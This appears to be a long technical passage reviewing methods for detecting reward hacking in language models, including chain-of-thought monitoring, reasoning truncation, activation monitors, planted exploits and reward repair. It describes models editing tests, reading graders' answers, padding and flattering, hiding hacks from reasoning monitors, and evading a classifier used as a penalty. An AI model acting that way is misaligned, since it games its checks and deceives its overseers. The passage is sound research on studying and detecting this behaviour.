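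The absence of a template doesn't show that a policy isn't reward hacking, either. In the same experiments, the proxy reward favoured lies that the detector missed. Even with the detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the 1B Llama model's responses and 14% of the 405B model's were deceptive and undetected. In one test conversation, an activist asked whether a protest was on track, and the model offered plausible advice but left out that the target company had obtained the activist's personal data. The phrasing was normal, so a reader could have caught the omission only by comparing the answer with the facts in the prompt.

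A policy with severe templating and no artifacts gets the same averaged score, 0.5, as one with moderate amounts of both. It is better to report the two scores separately and to score the reference policy's responses the same way.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it may contain the plan for an exploit. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes coherent reasoning that set out strategies to subvert the task. In agentic coding environments, a GPT-4o monitor that read the reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

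Quan and colleagues found that access to the reasoning helped judges less consistently. Removing it from transcripts lowered the AUROC of their strongest judge from 97.7% to 95.0%, made no difference for GPT-5 Nano, and raised Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC from 77.9% to 84.9%. Long reasoning may distract a weak judge or lead it to classify the response as legitimate. All three judges did far worse when given only the reasoning, with AUROCs from 58.8% to 65.5%.

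A written plan to read the grader's answers is close to sufficient evidence of an exploit if the policy then writes code that reads them, but not if it considers the plan and drops it. Reasoning that never mentions an exploit is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the written text may leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines this problem. A policy also may not need to reason about an exploit to use it.

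### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test that does not rely on what the reasoning admits. They assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. If so, a policy that uses a loophole can earn its reward long before the written reasoning has reached an answer. The test works as follows:

1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning at several points, measured as percentages of its length.
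2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, which forces the model to answer immediately.
3. Score the forced answers with the proxy reward. For mathematics, the researchers averaged five answers sampled at temperature 0.7. For code, they took one answer and used the share of tests it passed, or full marks if it exploited a loophole in the reward.
4. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
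5. Flag the response if its area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

The next table gives invented rewards for three responses.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution to a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Answer copied from the prompt | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Honest solution to an easy problem | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

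To test the method, Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, one loophole put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and another made the reward accept any negative number as correct. In code, one loophole put a solution in the prompt, and another made the reward accept any program that contained the word "else". The researchers labelled a response a hack if it stopped earning reward once they replaced the hint in the prompt with a wrong one or removed the flaw from the reward.

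The truncation test outperformed a larger model that read the complete reasoning. When a 3B model had learned to use hints in the prompt, the test reached an F-1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the larger model. In code, the test scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. The larger model also did badly when the reward accepted negative numbers, because the policy often reasoned correctly and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. The truncation test caught this because the forced early answers were already negative.

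During training on the disguised answers, KL divergence and reasoning length each rose in much the same way whether or not the model had access to the loophole, so neither measure could be used to identify the hacking model. The truncation score rose sharply only for the hacking model.

A model can earn reward early in its reasoning without hacking. The question may be easy, as in the table's last row, or the model may have memorized the answer. With four answer options, guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 before any reasoning. Training may also have taught the model to solve problems sooner and spend the rest of its reasoning on checks. The non-hacking models' scores stayed flat in these experiments, which is somewhat reassuring, but they might not in a run with larger gains in skill.

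Restricting the test to problems that the reference policy usually fails removes most of the easy problems. Comparing the scores with those of a clean run on the same problems helps with the easy ones that remain. The threshold also assumes that the original policy was not already hacking.

The test can miss exploits too. A coding agent that searches files for the grader's stored answers may need most of its reasoning to find them, so its curve would rise late. One of the smaller models in the study stopped writing reasoning when it learned to insert "else", so the test had no reasoning to cut.

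### When training changes only what the policy writes

Reasoning becomes much less informative if training has put pressure on its wording. Google introduced its approach to one model's safety in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which the reward took account of the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

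| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Searching the reasoning for words such as "hack" would have suggested that the problem was shrinking, when it was probably growing. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the change.

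The figures also show that after such training, reasoning that doesn't mention hacking is weaker evidence that a response is clean. Suppose a response has a 20% probability of being a hack, and clean responses never mention hacking. If the response's reasoning doesn't mention hacking, the probability drops to 2.7% at the starting rate of unmentioned hacks, but only to 8.3% at the final rate.

An ordinary KL penalty can have a similar effect. In *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute trained models on programming problems that they could almost never solve. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them, but the models learned to cheat anyway. When training included a KL penalty, Olmo-3-32B's reasoning was less likely to match its actions, consistently across three random seeds. With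 Qwen-2.5-32B, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and close to 100% with it.

The researchers' best explanation is that these exploits need no written reasoning, so the reward depends only on the code, while the penalty pulls the reasoning back towards the reference policy's attempts to solve the problem properly. Applying the penalty to the code alone roughly halved the mismatch rate. The three exploits were simple and worked on every problem, so a policy that needs to reason to find an exploit may behave differently.

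UK AISI found much lower divergence on the reasoning tokens when the reasoning concealed the hack than when training had rewarded the model for describing it. Low divergence over the whole response can therefore come from long, normal-looking reasoning followed by a short exploit. Evaluators should measure the reasoning and the final answer separately, and check whether training penalized the reasoning in any way, including for KL divergence or length. If it did, they should judge the policy by its answers and actions, and count the reasoning as evidence only when it reveals an exploit.

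## Signals inside the policy and the reward model

Readers can miss an exploit that is phrased normally, and a second reward model can share the first one's mistakes. Evaluators can also examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. A reward model reduces thousands of them to one score, so two responses with the same score can have very different activations.

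### Outliers in a compressed reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with a narrow middle. An encoder turns each prompt and response into a short vector, with 128 numbers in the best setting, and a small network calculates the reward from that vector alone. Training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

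Here $y_w$ is the response people preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $p(s\mid x,y)$ the encoder's distribution over vectors. The first term improves the prediction of human preferences. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes information about the response in the vector, so the vector tends to lose details that don't help predict preferences.

The comparison data are the reference policy's responses. GPT-4 labelled the trained policy's responses as overoptimized if they were excessively cautious, missed the user's intent or repeated themselves. Across 16 datasets, the labelled responses tended to lie far from the reference policy's in the compressed space. To track this during training, Miao and colleagues group the trained policy's vectors into clusters and calculate

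$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i n_i d_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of responses in cluster $i$ and $d_i$ is the distance from its centre to the nearest reference response. With 900 responses at a distance of 0.2 and 100 at a distance of 5, this Cluster Separation Index is 680. In one run with an ordinary reward model, it jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

The index grows with the number of responses, so comparing checkpoints requires the same number from each. It can also miss an exploit inherited from the reference policy, because a cluster of exploiting responses adds almost nothing to the index, however large it is, if even one reference response lies near its centre.

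*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* replaces the nearest response with the whole reference distribution. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_M(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's vectors. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 2 units from the mean on the first coordinate has a distance of 2, while one only 0.5 units away on the second has a distance of 5. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, 14% of them lie beyond the first distance and about four in a million beyond the second.

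The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of reference vectors should lie that far out, and reports the share it flags. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this share stayed low early in training on ordinary reward models and later rose sharply. The method is expected to flag about 1% of untouched reference responses, but the real figure may be higher because the researchers discarded extreme reference responses to make the distribution closer to normal. Evaluators should therefore measure the share on fresh reference responses first.

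Both measures are again distances from the reference policy, so benign deviations can raise them too. Compression may remove changes that people don't care about, such as a new greeting, but it should preserve real improvements. A policy that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could therefore become an outlier because training worked. But improvement doesn't always produce many outliers. Policies trained on InfoRM produced few on helpfulness prompts, even though GPT-4 preferred their responses in 57% of comparisons with the reference policy and preferred the reference policy's in only 16%.

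GPT-4's labels also covered only familiar kinds of hacking, which a careful reader could have spotted, so a subtler exploit would have counted as normal. In an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so evaluators would have to train a compressed reward model for this purpose. They can still use the compressed model to examine a policy that was trained on an ordinary reward model. If the human raters liked flattery, the compressed model would probably treat flattery as relevant to quality.

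### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure the policy's own activations. They add up the absolute values of the activations entering the last layer and subtract the same sum for those leaving it:

$$\Delta E=\|h^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1-\|h^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1.$$

If $(3,-2,1)$ enters and $(1,-2,1)$ leaves, the energy loss is 2. This loss is averaged over a response's tokens and compared with the reference policy's value on the same prompts.

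In four models, energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning, so some increase is normal. It rose more in responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks, and Miao and colleagues report over 95% agreement between these labels and human judgement. Their definition associates hacking with an "excessive" increase, but they give no number for it.

They propose that high energy loss makes a response depend less on its prompt, and support this with a bound on the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between prompts and responses:

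$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is a positive constant, and $\alpha$ is the average of $\|h^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1$ minus the average of $\|h^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1$. If those averages cover the same prompts, $\alpha$ is the average energy loss with its sign reversed, and the expectation is the variance of energy loss across prompts. Adding the same amount to the energy loss on every prompt would then leave the bound unchanged, so the theorem doesn't explain why a higher average should make responses less relevant.

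The experiments are better evidence. In three models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on the conversation, measured by how much the conversation helped predict them.

Changes other than reward hacking could also raise energy loss. The paper derives a similar bound for entropy, so a policy that has harmlessly concentrated on a few good answers might also show higher energy loss. Most of the observed increase came from smaller activations leaving the last layer. Llama-style models normalize these activations before calculating token probabilities, so halving them all before normalization would change the energy loss but barely affect the responses. As with KL divergence, the most useful baseline is a clean run with the same model and training recipe.

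### Equal scores, different activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector, called the Auditor, on an ordinary reward model's activations. A policy called the Hacker learns to earn high reward without triggering the Auditor, and the Auditor in turn learns from the Hacker's latest responses.

The genuine training examples are preferred responses from the preference dataset, checked with task-specific measures. To pick out exploits among the Hacker's responses, the researchers score each one as

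$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards. $C$ is the cosine similarity between the change in activations from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the rewards for the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses are 1, 2 and 4, so that $G=2$. If the two changes point in similar directions, with $C=0.9$, the score is 0.2. If $C=0.1$, the score is 1.8, and the Hacker's response is a likely exploit.

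The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two count columns cover responses with a proxy reward above 0.85. The last column gives the share of all the policy's outputs that eventually had high reward but activations on the suspicious side of the Auditor's boundary. These outputs are suspected but unconfirmed exploits.

| Type of exploit | Genuine, high reward | Exploiting, high reward | Suspicious share of all outputs |
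|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 26% |
| Length | 10 | 109 | 40% |
| Code | 2 | 303 | 42% |

The rewards of genuine and exploiting responses overlapped, but their activations were separated. In a further test on 500 genuine and 500 exploiting responses, all with high reward, the average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89. On average, the Auditor assigned a 0.89 probability of being genuine to the genuine responses and 0.21 to the exploits.

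An average over the whole policy can miss such a subgroup. Suppose 26% of responses lose one point of quality and the other 74% gain 0.4 points. Average quality still rises by about 0.04 points. Average distance in activation space has a similar weakness, because 26% of responses moving by 4 units while the rest stay put gives the same average as every response moving by 1.04. Plotting the full distribution at each checkpoint would show a second group forming.

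The separation in the plot arises partly because the labelling rule uses the same direction in activation space. When Beigi and colleagues removed the direction term, the Auditor's average AUROC fell only from 82% to 78%. On a test set where direction pointed to the wrong answer, the full Auditor still reached 79%.

Authorship is a harder problem because the genuine examples come from the dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly have learned to recognize the Hacker's writing. A training experiment somewhat eases this concern. When the Auditor reduced the reward for suspicious responses, Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate was 36.4%, compared with 67.6% under ordinary training, while its helpfulness score was nearly the same (78.6 versus 79.2). An Auditor that flagged everything a trained policy wrote would probably have hurt helpfulness more. For code, only two genuine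 responses had high reward, so the plot provides little evidence about false alarms.

The published error rates also need careful interpretation. For length, the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and a miss rate of 6.8%. These rates imply an AUROC of at least 89%, but the paper reports an AUROC of 79% for an Auditor trained and tested on length. The figures must come from different test sets, so a likelihood ratio calculated from the error rates would be too high for the harder set.

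An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 75–77%. Transfer to or from code gave only 55–62%. Beigi and colleagues say the method may miss failures that follow the preference direction or come from flaws in the preference data, and padding that human raters liked could be both kinds of failure.

### Monitoring the policy as it writes

Other monitors read the policy's activations while it generates a response. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They used sparse autoencoders, a type of neural network, to break activations into a small number of active features, and trained a classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart at every token.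 A response's score is the classifier's output averaged over tokens and layers.

The monitor was then tested on versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, and its scores generally rose with that percentage. For these mixtures and the version trained only on hacking examples, the monitor's F-1 scores against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. However, the monitor's training labels were based on which version wrote the text, not on whether a particular response was a hack. The monitor could therefore have learned other differences between the two datasets, such as their style or topics. Every mixture also used the same hacking dataset, so the test included no new exploits. None of the versions learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

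Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) labelled behaviour instead. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems, using prompts that permitted cheating. With a neutral prompt, the model took a shortcut in only 0.9% of attempts. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 attempts based on their final files, tests and results, and a rule marked the rest as clean. A human annotator, assisted by a language model, agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 305.

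Failed attempts to cheat counted as positives. On problems where the policy could edit the tests, the main activation monitor detected attempts with an AUROC of 98.1%, but only 65% when the researchers trained it to recognize successful cheating alone.

This monitor uses activations from two layers to score each token, then averages the eight highest scores so that a long stretch of ordinary code doesn't dilute a brief sign of cheating. The AUROCs below compare attempts at the same problem, so a monitor can't do well just by recognizing problems that invite cheating.

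| Evidence | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 22 simple features of the final files | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Activations | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Both, with additional activation scores | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The simple features did almost as well as the activations because these exploits are visible in the code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about exploits that leave the output looking normal. The activation monitor has a clearer advantage in speed, since it already had an AUROC of 94.9% three-quarters of the way through the final turn.

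Results on unfamiliar exploits were mixed. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind of exploit out of training, the monitors detected solution shortcuts with an AUROC of 99%, but test tampering with only 76–82%. On a different programming benchmark, one activation monitor reached 91.7%, but the version that had done best in cross-validation reached only 63.4%, so the best cross-validation result did not correspond to the best transfer. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the team trained a new monitor on that model's activations, so they did not test whether a monitor transfers between models.

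A monitor also becomes less independent once training uses it. When Jiang and colleagues penalized responses flagged by a text classifier, the policy learned to cheat in ways the classifier missed, and the classifier's AUROC fell from 96% to 14% by step 240. Their activation monitor remained accurate when used as a penalty in runs of up to 360 steps, but they caution that longer training or a stronger policy might evade it.

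### The weight of an alarm when the outputs look clean

The combined HACKTRACE monitor caught 99% of shortcuts with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only 47% of its alarms would be correct at the neutral prompt's shortcut rate of 0.9%.

An internal signal is harder to interpret when readers and tests have found nothing, because any remaining exploits are ones those checks missed, and the signal may miss more of them too. Suppose the checks leave a 10% chance that a run involves hacking, and the signal appears in 80% of known hacking runs and 20% of clean ones. If the 80% rate also holds for hacking the checks missed, seeing the signal raises the probability to 31%. If the rate for those cases is only 40%, seeing the signal raises the probability to 18%, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to 7.7%.

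None of these studies measures how well a monitor detects exploits that careful readers miss. Their labels depend on visible behaviour, on a rule about activations or on which model wrote the text. An internal signal alone is therefore a reason to investigate a policy further, but not enough to conclude that the policy is reward hacking. The signal deserves more weight if it stays low in clean runs with the same training recipe and has detected similar exploits planted deliberately in the same model.

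The signal also helps evaluators choose which responses to read. They can compare the responses that score highest on it with others, without knowing which are which. If the high-scoring responses share a flaw that earns reward, that flaw is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than the signal itself. If they differ only in a harmless habit, the high scores probably reflect a benign deviation. If readers find no difference, the high scores remain unexplained.

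## Changing the reward or the task to test the cause

A habit can spread while reward rises even if the reward model does not reward it. Singhal grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared those from before and after RLHF within each group. For long-form question answering (WebGPT), answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average and reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. Thus 2% of the gain did not depend on length, compared with 27% for conversations (RLCD) and 53% for technical questions (Stack).

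These figures have several possible explanations. The reward model may favor longer answers, or it may favor useful information that takes more words to convey. The training algorithm may also lengthen answers regardless of reward, as GRPO can because it divides by answer length. To find the cause, evaluators have to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They can edit answers and rescore them, add or remove an opportunity to exploit the reward, or fix the reward and retrain the policy.

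### Editing answers to test the reward

This test needs pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature. A language model can write them, but it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, apparently because the rewriter had also fixed the typos. Rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that an opening vowel has no effect on the reward, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the reward by two points.

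The full procedure is:

1. Sample answers from both the reference policy and the trained policy.
2. Rewrite each answer to add or remove the feature, then rewrite the result to reverse the change.
3. Score both rewrites with the proxy reward.
4. Show the same pairs to independent judges, without the scores.
5. Compare how often the reward model and the judges prefer the version with the feature.

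Rewriting twice gives an unbiased estimate of a feature's effect on the reward if rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature, and if those side effects change the reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the feature. Length may violate the first condition, because a rewriter asked to lengthen an answer may add facts. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

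Mathematics problems make it easier to hold content fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with two versions of the correct answer, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. A reward model that ignored padding would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was long, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. A team therefore has to test the reward model it used.

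The confidence an answer expresses is easier to edit. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature is a flaw only if people don't share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which used double rewriting, reward models strongly preferred answers formatted as lists, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. Language models are risky substitutes for human judges in this comparison, because they preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

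Other reward models can serve as a further control. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a reward model that preferred the answer containing the keyword "AI" in 76.9% of 1,000 pairs with otherwise similar content. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without the keyword. *RewardExplainer* (2026) keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with people and edits in both directions confirm the effect.

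A positive result shows that the reward is misspecified, but not that the policy exploits the flaw. The feature's contribution to the policy's gain is roughly its effect on reward multiplied by the change in how often it appears. If padding adds 0.3 standard deviations of reward and the share of padded answers rose from 10% to 60%, padding accounts for about 0.15 standard deviations of the gain. If the total gain is 1.5 standard deviations, most of it came from something else.

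### Removing or planting an exploit

If a policy depends on a loophole, closing it should lower the policy's apparent success. In an invented example, a coding agent can edit the tests that grade it, and the evaluator makes those tests read-only. The table shows the share of tasks that pass.

| Policy | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 35% | 34% |
| Trained policy | 70% | 45% |

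The trained policy loses 25 percentage points and the reference policy loses one, so about 24 points of the trained policy's success depended on editing tests. It still beats the reference policy by 11 points when the tests are read-only, which suggests that it also learned something useful. A harmless change, such as moving the tests to another folder, can serve as a control. If that change lowers the trained policy's success just as much, the original drop may be due to the unfamiliar setup.

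Developers can also close the loophole before training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A program could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly. Control models were trained in the same environment with every vulnerability patched. If a behaviour appears only in the models trained with the vulnerabilities, the loophole is its likely cause.

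The opposite intervention is to plant an exploit and record whether the policy uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in 21 text games by adding a simulated file system that contains both ordinary files and planted exploits, such as a file with the game's solution. Because the exploits' locations are known in advance, a program can check every action and flag their use without a human reader or a language-model judge. Opening the solution file counts as a hack, as does using a planted bug, such as one in Wordle that completes short guesses with letters from the secret word.

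Twelve models played five sequences of three games in each setting, and the hack rate is the share of sequences with at least one hack.

| Planted exploit | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| Opponent's instructions open to reading | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| Opponent's instructions open to editing | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

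Overall, an average of 17.2% of sequences contained a hack. Because one hack is enough to count a whole sequence, the rate per game could be as low as 5.7%. In further experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder and less common as the solution file became harder to find. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

Automatic recording shows whether the action happened, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident, and the standard instructions did not forbid reading other files. A flagged action also may not improve the result. Reading the solution consistently helped models win, but triggering some of the bugs did not.

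How often a policy uses planted exploits is weak evidence of how often it uses natural ones, because the designer decides how easy the planted ones are to find. A model that ignores a planted solution file may still pad its answers if its reward model scores padded answers higher. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that training on invented rules with planted loopholes soon stopped producing new exploits, while training on realistic regulations kept producing them after earlier ones were closed.

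These games also tested finished models, so their results do not show which training reward taught the behaviour. Running the reference policy on the same tasks helps narrow down the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 in this way with its sibling DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had further reinforcement learning, and reports substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Repairing the reward and training again

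The most direct test of a flawed reward is to remove the flaw and repeat the training:

1. Change the reward as narrowly as possible, for example by training the reward model on extra pairs in which the padded answer loses. Repeat the editing test to confirm that padding no longer pays and that other preferences have not changed.
2. Start again from the same reference checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings. Train several seeds with the original reward and several with the repaired one.
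3. Add a control that keeps the original flaw but matches the repaired runs in length and KL divergence. A length target and an earlier stopping point can achieve this. Without the control, quality might recover only because the repaired policy moved less.
4. Count the suspected behaviour in every run and score the answers with an independent measure.

| Suspected behaviour after repair | Quality relative to the matched control | Likely explanation |
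|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Higher | The flaw caused the behaviour and the harm |
| Disappears | Same | The behaviour was harmless, or another exploit replaced it |
| Disappears | Lower | The behaviour was useful |
| Remains | Any | The reward still pays for it, or it came from the starting model or the algorithm |

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested an automated repair outside language models. In one of their four simulators, an agent should water tomatoes, but the proxy reward treats every tomato as watered whenever the agent stands at a sprinkler. Their method adds a learned correction to the proxy:

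$$r_{\mathrm{repaired}}=r_{\mathrm{proxy}}+g.$$

The method learns $g$ from preferences between the trained policy's behaviour and the reference policy's. It discourages corrections where the original proxy ranked the two correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, it mainly lowers the reward of the worse behaviour. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four simulators. Without these restrictions on $g$, results were worse and less stable, partly because the correction also raised the reward for poor actions that the reference policy took.

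The repaired rewards also worked when the researchers trained new policies from different seeds in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators. But the glucose policy deteriorated with much longer training, so a repair that works for one training length may fail for another. The evidence is also limited because the experiments used only three seeds and simulated preferences from the true reward instead of collecting them from people.

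### What happened when researchers repaired length rewards

Singhal's experiments come closest to this test for RLHF. Two of the changes altered the reward model's training data. One balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often. The other added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to a different prompt. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF, as judged by language models simulating human raters.

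| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Original reward, rescaled | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced data | not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Added pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

On WebGPT, the added pairs cut the average answer by 91 tokens with almost no loss in the win rate, so these judges seem to have placed no value on most of the extra length. But rescaling the original reward had the same effect, so the result can't be attributed specifically to the added pairs. On Stack, both repairs improved the win rate by a similar amount, although one shortened answers by 109 tokens and the other by just one. Shorter answers therefore can't explain both improvements, and each repair probably changed other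 preferences too. On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation between length and reward only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the repair itself largely failed.

Singhal's length-only reward, which was higher the closer an answer came to a target length, provides the reverse test. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

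Repairing a reward can also create new flaws. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, retraining reward models on edited pairs reduced their disagreement with people about vagueness by 22.8 percentage points. But the retraining overcorrected, so disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. If the original exploit disappears but quality does not recover, evaluators should check the new policy for a new exploit before concluding that the old reward was not at fault.

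OpenAI's response to the goblin habit shows how hard it is to isolate a cause afterwards. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. It attributes the drop in the habit in one existing model to retiring the personality, which required no new training. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, still showed the habit. Testing the reward's role would have required changing only the reward and retraining from a checkpoint that didn't already favour goblins.

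A repair can appear to work only because of differences between seeds. If the repair has no effect, all three repaired runs will still beat all three control runs 1 time in 20. With two runs of each kind, the chance is 1 in 6, and with five it is 1 in 252. *Shallow Beliefs* reports four or five runs per condition for this reason.

### Two policies at the same divergence

In an invented case, two policies start from the same reference policy but are trained against different reward models. Both have diverged from the reference by 12 nats per response and raised their proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations. The first writes instructions as numbered steps, while the second surrounds its instructions with filler.

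The independent measure is the share of 1,000 held-out tasks that people complete correctly using the policy's answers. With the reference policy's answers, people complete 60% of the tasks correctly, and differences of less than about four percentage points could be chance. In the table, "the feature" means numbered steps for the first policy and filler for the second.

| Measurement | Numbered steps | Filler |
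|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers edited answers with the feature | 80% | 78% |
| People prefer edited answers with the feature | 76% | 30% |
| Proxy gain with the feature removed before scoring | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Tasks completed, original answers | 72% | 52% |
| Tasks completed, feature removed from answers | 61% | 60% |
| Tasks completed, retrained without a reward for the feature | 61% | 66% |
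| Tasks completed, matched control | 71% | 54% |

The edited pairs reveal a flaw in the second reward model but not in the first, which scores numbered steps about as highly as people do. Removing the numbered steps or the filler before scoring stops the policies from earning reward for them. Both policies then lose most of their proxy gain, so most of each gain came from these features. But people complete fewer tasks without the numbered steps and more without the filler.

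Retraining confirms the difference between the two policies. For each policy, the team trains five seeds on the changed reward and five matched controls on the original one. When numbered steps are no longer rewarded, the first policy returns to ordinary prose and its answers become less useful. The second policy stops padding once the reward for filler is removed, and its task completion rate is 12 percentage points higher than its control's. The control has the same length and divergence but still replaces useful sentences with filler.

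The first policy's change is a benign deviation, but the second policy is reward hacking because it earns reward for filler that makes its answers worse than the reference policy's. The first reward model could still have a flaw that its policy has not exploited. If that reward model also scores the version with filler higher in 65% of edited pairs, while people prefer that version in 30%, further training could teach the first policy to pad its numbered steps.
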